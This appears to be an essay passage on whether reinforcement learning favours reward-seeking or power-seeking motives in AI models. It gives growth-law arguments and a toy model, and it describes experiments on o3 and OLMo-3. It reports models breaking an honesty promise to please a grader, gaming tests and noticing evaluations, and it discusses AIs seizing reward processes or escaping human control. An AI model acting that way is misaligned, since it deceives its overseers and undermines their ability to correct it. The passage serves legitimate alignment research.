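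Christiano worries that training could favour influence-seeking, because many different goals would lead an AI to seek influence, while the goal its developers intended is a much narrower target. But he notes that training changes successful policies gradually, so the AI might already be doing roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. He doubts that this protection would last, because if a capable AI still has an imperfect idea of the intended goal, becoming slightly more influence-seeking could raise its score as much as understanding the goal slightly better.

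### What an early lead protects

The growth laws fit the reassuring argument better than the frightening one. In Geodesic's model of motives, if an honest motive and an influence-seeking motive earn exactly the same reward, the one that starts out more common becomes even more common. Self-reinforcement would therefore help an AI that did roughly the right thing early on to keep doing so.

The number of goals that lead to influence-seeking matters less than it might seem. Suppose 50 such goals each control 0.1% of a model's attempts, or 5% in total. Under the softmax policy gradient, a rare goal's probability of controlling an attempt grows at a rate proportional to the square of that probability. The 50 goals' combined share would therefore grow only a fiftieth as fast as the share of a single goal that controlled 5% of attempts. The 50 goals would grow faster if they all relied on one circuit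 for gaining influence, because reinforcing any of them would then strengthen the rest.

Reflection applies the probability-times-advantage rule to whole behaviours in language models, and the rule does not depend on what the behaviour is. If a model writes short paragraphs in 40% of attempts with an average advantage of 0.1, the habit's score rises in proportion to 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. If it tries to get extra access to a computer in 2% of attempts with an average advantage of 0.5, the score for that behaviour rises in proportion to 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. The harmless habit gains four times as much, even though its average advantage is one fifth as large.

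Reflection found that a behaviour's frequency after supervised fine-tuning helped predict its frequency after RL, but that RL could still change it dramatically. Predictions improved when they also included how much the reward favoured the behaviour. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* likewise considers both how much acting on a motive causes training to select it and how likely the motive was to arise. For influence-seeking to prevail if it started out rare, it would have to earn more reward than competing motives or earn it in more situations.

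### The advantage of being useful everywhere

Suppose an AI trains on 100 kinds of task, with 1,000 attempts at each. A trick that works on only one kind can earn reward at most 1,000 times. Working out what the grader will check could help on all 100,000 attempts. If the AI does this on only 2% of attempts, it still does so 2,000 times.

Turner has made this argument about a shard for seeking power, since power is useful for many goals. Ajeya Cotra made a related argument in 2022 about attempts to game the training signal, which can increase reward on any task whose grader makes mistakes.

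The argument depends on transfer between tasks. On any single kind of task, the AI in this example may use the local trick 980 times and think about the grader only 20 times. The broad motive gains overall only if practice on one kind of task also strengthens it on the others. That would happen if the same circuit served every kind of task, like the shared pathway in the neural race. The broad motive, like that pathway, would then grow because it is more useful, which would not be evidence of self-reinforcement.

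Breadth also favours reward-seeking more than power-seeking. Every RL task has a source of reward, but many offer no power worth having. Acquiring money or allies won't help a model solve an equation. Power is more useful in long tasks where an agent can obtain more computing time or wider permissions, so the argument for a power-seeking shard depends on how many such tasks the training includes.

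Many harmless skills and motives are broad too. One reader of *Physics of RL*, the 2026 essay with the toy model of reward-seeking, pointed out that arithmetic probably generalises well, though it isn't a form of reward-seeking. Trying to do what the user asked is also useful on almost every task. If an honest motive and a reward-seeking motive are equally broad, the difference in how much they are reinforced comes from cases where the grader rewards something the user didn't want, like the fake diamonds in Wentworth's objection to Turner.

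Developers can try to remove that difference. In inoculation prompting, they tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable, so a model that cheats is also following instructions. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that such techniques can let aligned motives earn nearly as much reward as any other. But Puria (2026) warns in *Puria's Shortform* that inoculation prompting might simply strengthen reward-seeking and tie it to particular kinds of task.

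### A model of varied training

*Physics of RL* expresses the breadth argument in equations. Its model can approach each task by reasoning about reward or by using a task-specific method. Both approaches improve with practice and can eventually reach the same level of success. Practice on one task also helps somewhat on similar tasks.

With only one task, reward-seeking can win if it starts out more successful and the local method doesn't catch up too quickly, or if it starts out equally successful but improves faster. Adding tasks helps reward-seeking if it carries over between them well enough.

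A simplified version of the model shows why. Let *p* be the probability that the model seeks reward on a task, and let *g* be how much more often this succeeds than the local method. There are *N* tasks, and a fraction *c* of each update to the motive carries over to every other task. Local methods don't carry over at all. Then

growth of the log-odds of *p* = *a* × [1 + *c*(*N* − 1)] × *p*(1 − *p*) × *g*,

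growth of *g* = −*b* × (1 − *p*) × *g*,

where *a* and *b* set how quickly the model learns the motive and the local methods. The second equation says that the lead shrinks as the model practises the local methods. Reward-seeking has to take over before its lead disappears.

If *p*₀ and *g*₀ are the starting values, reward-seeking ends up controlling most attempts when

(*ag*₀/*b*) × [1 + *c*(*N* − 1)] > 1/*p*₀ + ln[(1 − *p*₀)/*p*₀] − 2.

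For a rare motive, the right-hand side is close to 1/*p*₀, so the number of tasks needed is roughly inversely proportional to the motive's starting probability. The table shows this for *ag*₀/*b* = 1 and *c* = 0.1. Its last column instead uses the replicator equation, under which a motive's percentage growth doesn't depend on how common it is.

| Starting probability of reward-seeking | Tasks needed, softmax policy gradient | Tasks needed, replicator equation |
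|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 93 | about 7 |
| 1% | about 1,017 | about 30 |
| 0.1% | about 10,040 | about 53 |

In this model, self-reinforcement works against the rare motive. The ordinary policy gradient favours the local methods because the network already uses them most, and overcoming this takes a very large number of tasks. Without self-reinforcement, the number needed would grow only with the logarithm of the motive's rarity.

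The fuller simulations in *Physics of RL*, where some pairs of tasks are more alike than others, also produce a nearly straight boundary on log-log axes. Its slope is similar for several arrangements of the tasks. In these simulations, more varied training favours reward-seeking if reward-seeking gives an average advantage in skill and carries over between tasks at least as well as local methods do. But in the simplified version, extra tasks would make no difference if local methods carried over equally well, because those methods would then close the gap faster too.

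The December 2026 framework from Apollo Research and its collaborators similarly predicts that, at a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across tasks, such as seeking reward. Fixing the computing power strengthens the effect because spreading the same number of attempts over ten times as many tasks gives each task-specific method a tenth of the practice, while a motive that carries over completely gets as much as before.

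*Physics of RL* warns against taking the details of its model too seriously. The model puts every attempt into one of two categories and assumes that improving a local method doesn't make reward-seeking more successful. A reader also wanted the model to include how hard each approach is to learn. If reward-seeking still depends on the local skill for every task, a network might do better to use its capacity for those skills.

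The essay proposes a test with language models. Experimenters would choose tasks where reasoning about reward helps, fine-tune a model to reason this way some of the time, and then run RL on one task or on many. If the theory is right, the motive should need less strengthening from fine-tuning when there are more tasks.

### Successive versions of o3

It is hard to tell whether a real model seeks reward, because a model that does what its grader wants usually behaves just like one that does what its developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told the two apart by changing what models believed their graders wanted. They studied checkpoints from one RL run of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

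The researchers made two copies of each checkpoint and fine-tuned them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents might state that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and that users prefer single ones, while the other copy's documents stated the reverse. If each copy then wrote code in the style its documents attributed to the grader, it was following the grader's preference over the users'.

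A model told only what the grader wants may infer that users want the same thing, so this doesn't work as a test. The researchers also avoided putting the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might then recognise the test. To check the method, they applied it to three models they had trained to please a grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and it correctly identified whom each had learned to please.

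They scored each test by the difference in log-odds,

logit *R*(grader wants *f*, other wants the opposite) − logit *R*(grader wants the opposite, other wants *f*),

where *R* is how often the model shows feature *f*. A positive score means that it sides with the grader. On 14 coding tests, the average score rose during RL when the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or European Union law, although the trend varied from test to test. It changed comparatively little when they set two of the other authorities against each other. This is a useful control, because a later checkpoint that had simply become better at acting on documents should have changed on both.

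The largest reported change was in a test where the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

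In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. The late checkpoint already broke its promise in roughly 87% of attempts before reading any documents, so the first set hardly changed its behaviour. The second set made it much more honest, which suggests that its dishonesty depended largely on what it thought the grader would reward. The early checkpoint broke its promise much less often after reading either set, perhaps because both sets made honesty more prominent.

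The models' written reasoning would have given a different impression. On the researchers' tests for reward-seeking, both checkpoints reasoned explicitly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts, so a monitor that counted such statements would have found almost no difference between them.

Højmark and colleagues also compared gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with a version trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the version trained to cheat. Training the model to exploit a grader in one way thus seems to have made it more responsive to graders in general. The breadth argument depends on this kind of transfer.

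The o3 results fit the prediction that RL strengthens a broadly useful motive. But the experimenters didn't vary the number or range of RL tasks, so the results don't test the effect of task diversity. They also didn't vary how common reward-seeking was at the start, so the results don't show whether it grew because it was already present or because it earned more reward.

### The attempt on OLMo-3

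*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports that the same effect did not replicate in OLMo-3. The model's developers had published versions from before and after RL with verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks such as code tests.

Differences between the two models might explain this. OLMo-3 is smaller and less capable, and Højmark and colleagues expect models that understand their own situation better to discover reward-seeking more easily. OLMo-3 had also gone through supervised fine-tuning and DPO before RL, so the comparison began at a different point in training. The method can also fail, since even the o3 team found that models often didn't recall the invented preferences in some test settings. None of the experiments isolates one of these causes.

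RL seems to have made OLMo-3 say more often that it is being tested. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* reports that the model began to say this more often during supervised fine-tuning, nearly stopped after DPO, and then said it more often again during RL. Two published 32-billion-parameter versions differ only in about three further weeks of RL, and the later one said it about twice as often. This doesn't contradict vigji's result, because a model can notice a test without caring more about the grader's preferences. But it does suggest that versions with different lengths of RL are worth comparing.

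The o3 study and vigji's attempt measured behaviour, but didn't identify the circuits that produced it or observe them competing during training. In o3, for example, the same circuits might have become better at using information about graders without displacing any circuit for honesty.

### From seeking reward to seeking power

Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to its estimate of what the grader rewards. A high score on the current task may be such a model's only goal, or it may be a means to another goal, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later. Their tests can't distinguish these cases, because both kinds of model would adjust their behaviour to the grader.

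To do well in training, an AI that wants long-term power has to reason that a high score today will help it gain power later, whereas an AI that values the score can aim for it directly. *Fitness-Seekers* argues that training may favour motives closer to selection for this reason. Seeking reward is only one such motive, and Redwood Research considers it far from certain that any of them will arise.

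A model that values reward might still try to gain power by taking control of the process that assigns reward, if it became able to. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes how such motives could lead to humans losing control, though it calls the analysis speculative. The behaviour it reports in current AIs is more limited, such as writing code that produces the expected test answers without solving the problem.

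Reward-seeking may also stay confined to certain settings. Puria suggests that models follow automated graders to the letter partly because they detect when one is scoring them, and that they may therefore follow people's intended meaning more closely elsewhere. My guess is that if developers tried to weaken reward-seeking by removing general knowledge about graders from the training data, it might instead become less tied to graders and spread to work for people.

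If a model only wants high scores, developers can still change what it does by correcting its grader. A model that seeks reward to protect some other goal may stop cooperating once graders can no longer affect that goal. This second case is closest to what Christiano fears. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, by the o3 researchers, lists first the question of whether reward-seeking models are harder to align, and says the case for expecting this is strongest for models that please their overseers now in order to achieve something else later.
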